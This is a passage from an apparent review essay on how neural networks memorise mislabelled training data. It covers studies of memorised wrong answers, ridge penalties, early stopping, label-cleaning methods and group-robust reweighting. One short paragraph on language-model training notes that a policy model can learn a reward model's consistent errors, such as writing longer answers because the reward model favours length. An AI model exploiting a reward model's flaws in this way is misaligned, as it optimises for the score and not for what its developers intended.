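The linear account does not explain the second row. In the small linear model, blanking the nuisance features after training leaves only the signal's contribution, which always has the right sign, so accuracy would be perfect. The networks' accuracy stayed at chance. Either they had not learned the rule, or they had learned it in a form that their output layer did not use, which Zhang and Liu leave open. One plausible reason is that too little error remains after memorisation to drive the network towards the rule, which is the explanation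 Bayat and colleagues give for minority examples.

Fixing the first-layer weights also removed 97% of the network's trainable weights, and Zhang and Liu did not run a control with equally few trainable weights elsewhere. In a partial control, fixing only the weights from the background noise removed 87% of the trainable weights and did not help at all, which suggests that the inputs are the cause rather than the number of trainable weights. However, in another task with a weaker signal and fewer hard examples, accuracy on the hardest examples stayed at 51–52% even without irrelevant inputs, so these inputs are not the only obstacle to learning a complex rule.

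### Wrong answers in small transformers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a network when it gives a memorised wrong answer. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on two tasks in which 5% of the training answers were wrong. One task was to add two four-digit numbers. Every digit in each wrong sum differed from the correct one, so partly correct addition could not produce it. The other was to answer two-step questions, such as who is the crush of Adam's mentor, which require working out who the mentor is and then recalling that person's crush. The trained models reproduced the wrong answers from the training data and still answered new questions almost perfectly.

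Du and colleagues applied the addition model's final output step to earlier layers, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. For the first digit of the mislabelled sums, the second-to-last layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. The last layer gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised one about 100%. On the two-step questions, a linear classifier trained on a hidden layer recovered the correct answer more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The models therefore still computed much of the right answer before replacing it. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of a mislabelled sum, the addition model completed the correct sum almost perfectly, although it had been trained only on a wrong answer to that sum.

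The two-step questions also allow a causal test of whether a model works out who the mentor is when it gives a memorised wrong answer, or links "Adam", "mentor" and "crush" directly to the wrong name. Du and colleagues deleted the directions in a hidden layer from which a linear classifier could read information about the mentor, and deleted a random direction as a comparison. Deleting the mentor information reduced correct answers to new questions the most, but it also made the memorised wrong answers much less likely.

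This is the best evidence that networks build exceptions on the computation of the right answer, but it is also compatible with a broader version of the linear account. The mentor's identity helps to distinguish one question from another, just as a photograph's grain helps to distinguish one cow from another. An intermediate result like this can therefore help the model work out the right answer to most questions and memorise the answers to a few.

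Another of their tests supports the original account more directly. The first digit of a sum depends mostly on the thousands digits of the two numbers, and on the hundreds digits only when there is a carry. Disabling the components that read the hundreds digits had little effect on correct answers, but it harmed memorised answers about as much as disabling those that read the thousands digits. Memorised answers therefore depend much more on nearly irrelevant digits than correct answers do.

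The activity of individual neurons shows how a network can do this without spoiling its other answers. In the addition model, one neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct sum is 7564), the neuron's activity on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Its overall pattern of activity became noisier but stayed recognisable. A linear model cannot make such a local exception. When Du and colleagues reset neurons in the higher layers to their activity before memorisation, the model stopped giving most of the wrong answers and still solved new sums.

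The main experiments used small models and two artificial tasks. Du and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the addition task, using the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. This network also computed the correct digit in earlier layers and replaced it in later ones.

### A rule that survives 80% wrong labels

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) train networks on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. The right answer depends on both numbers, so the network has no irrelevant inputs to use. It can fit a wrong label only through features it computes from those two numbers.

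Liu and Lu trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the 12,769 possible sums, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. Each hidden neuron has a weight for every possible first number a, second number b and answer c. In a closely related network that squares its neurons' inputs, the ideal solution is known. The weights of each neuron form three waves with the same frequency ω:

cos(2πωa/113 + φ₁), cos(2πωb/113 + φ₂), cos(2πωc/113 + φ₁ + φ₂).

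Squaring the sum of the first two waves produces, among other terms, a wave in a + b with the phase φ₁ + φ₂. The neuron multiplies this by the third wave. Across many neurons with different phases, the other terms cancel, and the score for an answer c becomes proportional to cos(2πω(a + b − c)/113). This is largest when c is the correct sum.

The trained networks used the more common ReLU activation, but most of their neurons contained a similar wave. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron and deleted everything else. Even after training with 80% wrong labels, the filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, while the deleted part mainly reproduced the wrong labels. The correct relation between the phases came from training, so the filter did not supply the rule by itself.

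This result agrees well with the linear account if we treat frequencies as features. The rule uses one strong component of each neuron, and the wrong labels use the many weaker ones. The result also shows that a network can contain an almost intact rule even when its answers are poor. But the filter works only because we know the form of the rule in advance, which we don't for tasks such as recognising cows.

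Liu and Lu also tried keeping only the neurons that could contribute most to the output. This improved accuracy on new sums, especially when few labels were wrong, but far less than the frequency filter did. Most neurons evidently contain some of the rule and some of the memorised labels. A filter on a transformer's output layer also had a smaller effect, raising accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowering the share of wrong labels that the transformer reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

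One variant of the network gave the same output for a + b and b + a, so it could not fit all the random wrong labels, which usually differed between the two orders. When Liu and Lu gave both orders the same wrong label, a large enough network of this type fitted all the wrong labels. Linear classifiers likewise cannot fit identical photographs with different labels.

### Layers, neurons and weight directions

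In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image networks with 10% wrong labels. They then reset one layer of a trained network to its starting values and retrained that layer on correctly labelled examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all of the wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them. This is evidence against researchers' long-standing suspicion that the last layers do the memorising.

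Maini and colleagues also compared the gradients from mislabelled and correctly labelled examples, which determine how each group changes the weights during training. The mislabelled tenth of the data produced a gradient about as large as that from all the correctly labelled examples together, and in nearly the opposite direction. In the small linear model, the two groups' effects on the signal weight also almost cancel at this noise rate.

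Their evidence on neurons is harder to reconcile with the linear account, in which a wrong label spreads over a vast number of small weights. Switching off about five neurons or channels was often enough to change a memorised prediction. Changing the prediction for a correctly labelled example took roughly three times as many. But the neurons that can change a prediction are not necessarily the only ones that store the label. The network has to overcome the signal to fit a mislabelled example, so a small disturbance may restore the correct answer.

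Training can also force a network to store wrong labels mostly in separate neurons. Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons for particular examples and activated them in training only when those examples came up. Switching off the reserved neurons afterwards reduced the share of wrong CIFAR-10 labels that the network reproduced from 99% to 3%, while accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell only slightly. Ordinarily trained networks have no reserved neurons, so this result does not show where they store wrong labels.

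Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks trained on wrong labels still hold information about the true ones. With 72% of the MNIST labels wrong, a fully connected network classified 34% of new digits correctly. A simple classifier built on its later layers with the same wrong labels classified more than 80% correctly. Some of this gain comes from the simple classifier, which averages over many examples and cannot memorise each label. But classifiers built on hidden layers often did better than the same classifier applied to the raw pixels, so the networks had learned something useful about the true classes as well as memorising the wrong labels, as in the linear account.

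In language models, the separation seems clearer between directions in weight space than between neurons. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) splits the weights of language models and image transformers into components according to how sharply the loss curves along them. Removing low-curvature components suppressed memorised content. The language models could still do general logical reasoning and answer questions from a supplied text, but they got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Weights that appear to serve only memorisation can therefore also support useful abilities. The memorised content was not specifically wrong labels, so this supports the linear account only by analogy.

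Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured how many directions the examples' gradients take in a network's last layer. If p_k is the share of the variation along the k-th direction, the effective rank is exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), which equals m when m directions have equal shares. The effective rank rose while networks fit wrong labels and fell afterwards. It peaked at about 29 with correct labels and 97 with 60% wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, 95% of the 100 examples that raised the rank most had wrong labels. Correctly labelled examples with a high loss contributed almost nothing, so the measure does not simply pick out hard examples.

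We would expect this rise if each wrong label pulled the weights in its own direction. However, gradients show how the examples would change the weights, and the network may store the labels elsewhere. The class labels alone could also produce much of the rise, because ten classes allow 90 combinations of true class and wrong label. These can create up to 90 gradient directions even if the network uses no detail of individual images.

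### Whether clean or wrong labels come first

Du and colleagues' models learned the rule before the wrong labels. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the correct answers to nearly all the mislabelled sums, even though it had never seen those answers. It began to switch to the wrong answers only after step 5,000, or about 250 passes through the data. The two-step model also learned the rule first, although it never got all the correct answers.

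In modular addition, Liu and Lu found the opposite order. The networks fitted wrong labels slightly earlier than clean ones, and accuracy on new sums often rose only long after the networks had fitted the whole training set. Until a network has learned the rule, it has to memorize the clean labels as well as the wrong ones. Liu and Lu attribute the wrong labels' small lead to training on all the data at once. Each update then improves the fit to every wrong label, and because there are fewer wrong labels than clean ones, each can receive a larger share of the improvement. They expect the lead to shrink or disappear when each update uses a different small batch.

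The small linear model can explain both orders, apart from the slight lead. When the model is trained on squared error, gradient descent fits the pattern shared by all examples 1 + 1/λ times as fast as it fits any individual pattern, where λ measures how weak the signal is. With the strong signal used earlier (λ = 0.01), it fits the shared pattern 101 times as fast, so the classifier gets the clean labels right long before it memorises the wrong ones. With the weak signal (λ = 100), it fits the shared pattern only 1% faster, so the classifier memorises clean and wrong labels at almost the same pace.

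Liu and Lu also report that wrong labels come first on MNIST, but those numbers do not show any memorisation. The table gives their results for the first two passes through the data.

| Wrong labels | Pass | Clean labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Wrong labels matched by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.3% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.9% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
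| 20% | 2 | 48.1% | 5.7% | 5.8% |

The last column gives the values expected from a network that has memorised nothing and recognises mislabelled digits as well as correctly labelled ones. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, one in nine of its mistakes matches the wrong label by chance. In the first pass, the network misclassified 97% of the digits, and a ninth of that is 10.8%. A network with very poor initial predictions would therefore produce the apparent lead of the wrong labels on MNIST without memorising any labels.

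### Which stages of language-model training fit wrong labels

Whether a language model fits its wrong labels completely depends largely on how many times it is trained on them. Du and colleagues trained their addition model on its data about 600 times, and Liu and Lu trained their networks on theirs 200,000 times. Language models are usually trained on their data far fewer times, although larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise it. None of these experiments measured how many wrong labels a large language model fits at each stage of its training, so we have to infer the differences between stages from how each stage works.

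In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of which it sees only once or a few times. It is unlikely to fit most errors that occur only once, but more likely to fit errors that are repeated. Du and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who extracted hundreds of training passages from the language model GPT-2 and later studied how memorisation depends on the number of copies in the data.

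Fine-tuning on a small set of questions and answers is closer to the experiments, especially when a developer trains on the set many times. With that much repetition, a large model can fit every wrong answer, including those that contradict what it learned in pretraining. The theory of interpolation applies most directly to this stage.

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its scores then guide further training of a language model. People often disagree about which answer is better, so many of the recorded choices act like wrong labels. If the reward model trains on each pair only once, it has little chance to memorise individual choices, and its training accuracy should stay close to its accuracy on new pairs. With repeated passes over the data, it can also fit the disputed choices.

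When the language model trains on the reward model's scores, it keeps producing new answers, so it has no fixed set of labels to memorise. It can still learn the reward model's consistent errors. For example, if the reward model favours long answers, the language model can learn to write longer ones, just as a document classifier can learn to label a certain kind of memo as a letter.

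## Whether stopping short of a perfect fit removes the harm

A developer can keep a classifier from memorising wrong labels by penalising large weights, ending training early or removing suspect labels. In the small model, the first two remedies reduce the harm from memorised labels gradually, with no abrupt change when the training error rises above zero.

### A ridge penalty in the small model

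Ridge regression minimises the squared training error plus ρ‖w‖². As ρ goes to zero, its solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator. Let R = kσ², the typical squared length of an example's nuisance part.

The ridge solution is again a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the coefficient of each example is its remaining error divided by ρ. The score of an example with coefficient α is at + Rα, where at comes from the signal and Rα from its own nuisance part. This gives ρα = y − at − Rα, and hence α = (y − at)/(R + ρ). Adding up the signal as before gives

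a = (1 − 2η)/(1 + (R + ρ)/(nμ²))

‖u‖² = (nR/(R + ρ)²) · [1 − 2a(1 − 2η) + a²].

When the signal is strong, a stays nearly constant until R + ρ approaches nμ². The bracket also stays nearly constant, so the nuisance weights are multiplied by about R/(R + ρ). The table uses the earlier values n = 1,000, k = 100,000, σ = 1, μ = 100 and η = 0.1, so nμ² = 100R. A flipped label counts as fitted if its margin is positive.

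| Penalty, ρ | Signal contribution, a | Nuisance norm, ‖u‖ | Margin of a flipped label | Aligned shift that cancels the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.060 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5R | 0.79 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| R | 0.78 | 0.030 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1.28R | 0.78 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 10R | 0.72 | 0.006 | −0.56 | 0.5 |
| 100R | 0.40 | 0.0007 | −0.38 | 2.2 |

The margin of a flipped label is (R − aρ)/(R + ρ), which reaches zero at ρ = R/a. This threshold is 1.25R for a very strong signal and 1.28R here, because the penalty has already lowered a slightly. Examples overlap slightly, so the classifier stops fitting the flipped labels one after another between about 1.2R and 1.4R. At 1.28R, the nuisance weights are still 44% of their interpolating size. An aligned shift of 0.12 standard deviations per feature is enough to cancel the signal, compared with 4.0 for an interpolator trained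 on correct labels.

The 44% figure applies to any method that scales down the nuisance features' contributions evenly, not only to ridge regression. These features must contribute 1 + a to give a flipped example a score equal to its label, but only slightly more than a to get the sign right. Such a method therefore stops fitting the flipped labels when the contributions fall to a/(1 + a) of their size at a perfect fit, which is 0.44 here.

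Early stopping gives the same share, but it can do much better. Gradient descent fits a strong signal much faster than individual labels, so the signal's contribution is already at 99% when the nuisance weights have reached only 5% of their final size. A classifier stopped at this point withstands an aligned shift of about one standard deviation per feature. The best time to stop is therefore long before the classifier first fits every label.

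A penalty helps much less against shortcuts. In the earlier version of the model with a shortcut that agrees with the class on 99% of examples, with μ = 30 and 10% wrong labels, the error on the minority is about 2.2% without a penalty. It falls to 1.3% near ρ = 3R, then rises towards 7.5% as the penalty grows. Only the few minority examples favour the signal over the shortcut, and a strong penalty limits how far they can move the weights. But the majority becomes steadily harder to disrupt with an aligned shift as the penalty grows.

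### Early stopping in networks

Wen and colleagues also proved that, in their linear model with a fixed number of features per example, early stopping can avoid the lasting error that noisy labels cause in the fully trained classifier. If the training steps are small enough and training stops at the right moment during the first pass through the data, the classifier's error goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

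Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that large networks may not need early stopping. They trained networks on correctly labelled images of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs, plus 1,400 images of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog", and tested them on new images of cats and dogs. Shallow networks and models with fixed features got worse as they fitted the cars, but the larger and deeper networks did best after fitting every random label. The result was similar when the random labels went to cats and dogs instead, and under several other training recipes.

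By contrast, the ResNets of Wen and colleagues lost accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 as they fitted the wrong labels. Those networks had to separate ten classes, and up to 60% of their labels were wrong, but it is unclear whether either difference explains the conflicting results.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also worked out when early stopping helps in kernel regression. In their model, part of the kernel learns a linear rule, with strength A, and the rest can only fit individual labels, with strength M. If a share ε of the labels is random and the ridge penalty is ρ, early stopping helps exactly when

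A > (M + ρ) / (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

For ε = 0.2, A must exceed about 0.69(M + ρ). Without a penalty, a kernel at this boundary fits every label and has the lowest test error of any kernel considered, at any stopping time. A kernel with a larger A can reach the same error with a suitable ridge penalty, but early stopping leaves its error slightly higher. For the kernel mapped in detail, stopping at the best moment lowers test error by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

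The penalty adds to M in this formula just as ρ adds to R in the small model. The test error depends on the sum, so self-induced regularisation can take the place of a penalty, but this holds only for test data like the training data. In the small model with very many nuisance features, two classifiers with the same R + ρ are equally accurate on such data, but the effect of an aligned shift is proportional to R/(R + ρ), so the classifier with the larger ρ is less affected.

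Few studies directly test early stopping on changed data. The satellite-image networks that did not fit every label showed no reversed relation, but they also differed in other ways from those that fit every label. Qiao and Low's networks lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after fitting less than a third of the wrong labels, so that loss did not require a perfect fit.

It is also hard to choose when to stop. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compares four stopping rules on simple networks. Stopping at the peak of a complexity measure worked at low noise but failed at high noise, and the experimenters needed clean validation labels to choose among the rules that do not use labels. Even clean labels may not be enough if the test data will change. In the ridge example with a shortcut, average accuracy on familiar data would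 barely change as the minority error rose.

Common regularisation methods often only delay memorisation. In *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) changed 80% of the MNIST training labels. A classifier whose weights contain no information about the individual changes can match at most 20% of the resulting labels, while one that stores a single bit per example could match about 60%. Networks trained with weight decay, or with dropout, which switches off random units during training, soon matched more than 20% and did poorly on clean validation data.

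Harutyunyan and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the main network's gradients without seeing the labels, and used those predictions to train the main network. Its training accuracy stayed near 20%, the ideal value here, and it did well on clean data.

### Removing suspect labels

Once a network has fitted a wrong label, its loss on that example is as small as on a correctly labelled one. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, showed that the gradient still gives the error away. Fitting a label shrinks the gradient but leaves its pattern across the weights largely intact. Their method has four steps:

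1. Compute each example's gradient, take absolute values and divide by their sum, so that only the pattern remains.
2. Average these patterns within each recorded class.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern, and recompute the gradient with that class as the label.
4. Flag the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the recorded class.

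The method needs no clean labels and no further training. On human labelling errors in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that the networks had already fitted, it found 31–72% of the wrong labels, and 94–98% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. When Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained, test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points.

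Judging by the small model, removing some of the wrong labels would only partly protect against an aligned shift, because the nuisance norm grows roughly with the square root of the noise rate. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, removing 72 of them cuts the nuisance norm to 55% of its original value, and removing 31 cuts it to 84%. Even with 72 removed, an aligned shift of about 0.11 standard deviations per feature cancels the signal, about the same shift as with a ridge penalty of R.

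The remaining wrong labels are skewed towards errors between similar classes. In CIFAR-100, the method found 54% of the errors between broad categories but only 28% of those within one. An error between similar classes may need less memorising, because fewer signal features contradict the wrong label, so the remaining errors could do less harm than one would expect from their number. Li and colleagues tested only on familiar data and did not report accuracy by subgroup.

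Cleaning can also remove useful examples. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports tests on 870,514 apps. Three detectors agreed on only 7,598 apps as suspected mislabels, and removing these made almost no difference. Removing the 264,694 apps that one detector flagged lowered the AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks apps, from about 0.79 to 0.77. The test labels contained the same kinds of error as the training labels, so the results could understate the benefit of cleaning.

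### Rare examples that are worth memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason to fit even suspicious labels. Suppose each class consists of many subpopulations, such as breeds of cattle seen from particular angles, and a learner cannot predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from it. When a subpopulation appears just once in the training data, the learner cannot tell whether that example represents a type that will come up again or an oddity that won't. If rare subpopulations together make up a large part of the data, a learner that ignores all such examples will make many avoidable errors at test time.

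Feldman's theorem puts a price on this. With correct labels, every single example that a learner fails to fit adds at least

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

to its expected error, where α is the frequency of a random subpopulation and n the number of training examples. This is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works it out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, the i-th most common of which has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The price is then 0.47/n per example. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type, and a learner that merely guesses their labels among ten classes has an error about 7 points higher than necessary.

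With label noise, the extra test error from not fitting a label is multiplied by κ, the margin by which the recorded label is more probable than any other. If two classes are equally likely beforehand and 10% of labels are flipped, κ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The learner should still fit the label, even though it will sometimes be wrong, but only when there are no similar examples to check it against. The brown cow labelled "camel" resembles many correctly labelled cows, and Feldman notes that memorising such an error is unnecessary and can do harm.

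The general idea has empirical support. Feldman describes later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang in which removing memorised examples from image datasets significantly lowered test accuracy. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites similar results for text, but warns that memorising errors may do harm when the noise rate is high and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

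Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, reach a related conclusion without rare types. They study linear regression with more features d than examples n. If the labels have a small noise variance s, the best predictor is a ridge regression whose average squared training error is only about

s²/(s + 1 − n/d).

With s = 0.01 and two features per example, this is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance. A learner that stopped when its training error matched the noise would stop too soon, because it would also leave part of the signal unlearned. For learners that fit much less closely, prediction error grows at least in proportion to training error.

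Even in this example, the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits the training data perfectly, has a prediction error about 0.0004 above the optimum. The result also depends on the signal being spread evenly over all directions, so the model has none of the nuisance features that make memorisation risky. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for classification.

Both theories measure error on data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so neither shows that memorisation is safe under an aligned shift. Feldman's argument does extend naturally to changes in how common each subpopulation is. If a rare subpopulation becomes ten times as common in the test data, fitting its only training example correctly reduces test error by ten times as much. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can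 also help a model handle combinations of rare features.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

The rare examples that a classifier most needs to learn often look like errors. According to the survey *SoK* (2023), which draws on Feldman, mislabelled examples and useful members of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. This is a problem for methods, including memorisation-aware training, that protect minority groups by giving more weight to high-loss examples.

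With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, about two thirds of the examples that memorisation-aware training emphasises would be mislabelled. Among land photographs labelled "waterbird", the share would be about seven in eight, and knowing the background of every photograph would not reduce it. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land, so this group would contain about 350 mislabelled landbirds and about 50 correctly labelled waterbirds.

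JTT is a method that trains a classifier, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong and trains again. The 2023 paper *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports that, under label noise, JTT mainly gave more weight to mislabelled examples and then memorised them through nuisance features. The paper's own method can give more weight only to groups that a simple rule can describe, which excludes scattered label errors. It had clearly better worst-group accuracy than JTT on noisy versions of Waterbirds and CelebA.

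*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* compares four methods on the same datasets:

- **Group DRO** gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss, using group labels for the training data.
- **AFR** retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that a first model predicted poorly.
- **Neighbour correction** changes labels to agree with those of similar examples and then retrains the last layer. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) introduced this approach.
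- **POTER**, the new method, gives more weight to training examples that resemble clean validation examples from the minority group of the same recorded class. It compares them using a pretrained network and ignores the loss.

The table gives worst-group accuracy when the experimenters flipped labels at random in all groups.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, 0% | CelebA, 10% | CelebA, 30% |
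|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| Neighbour correction | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

At 10% noise, the two methods that rely on the loss lost between 11 and 30 points. Neighbour correction did better, but when only minority labels were wrong, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% with 10% of them flipped to 7.5% with 60% flipped. Once most of a minority example's neighbours have the same wrong label, correcting by majority vote spreads the error. POTER still reached 78.3% with 60% flipped.

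POTER can tell rare examples from wrong labels because it has clean examples of both minority groups. The Waterbirds validation set contains 599 of these, while the training set has 240 minority examples. Few real projects have a clean reference set larger than the minority groups in their training data. The comparison also does not report how many wrong labels each classifier fitted, so it does not show how much of POTER's advantage comes from memorising less.

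*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) takes a similar approach. It estimates how much each example would improve accuracy on a small, carefully labelled set with known groups, and weights the example accordingly. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the data being reweighted were wrong, and nearly all mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. The paper recommends spending more of a limited label-checking budget on the small set with known groups.
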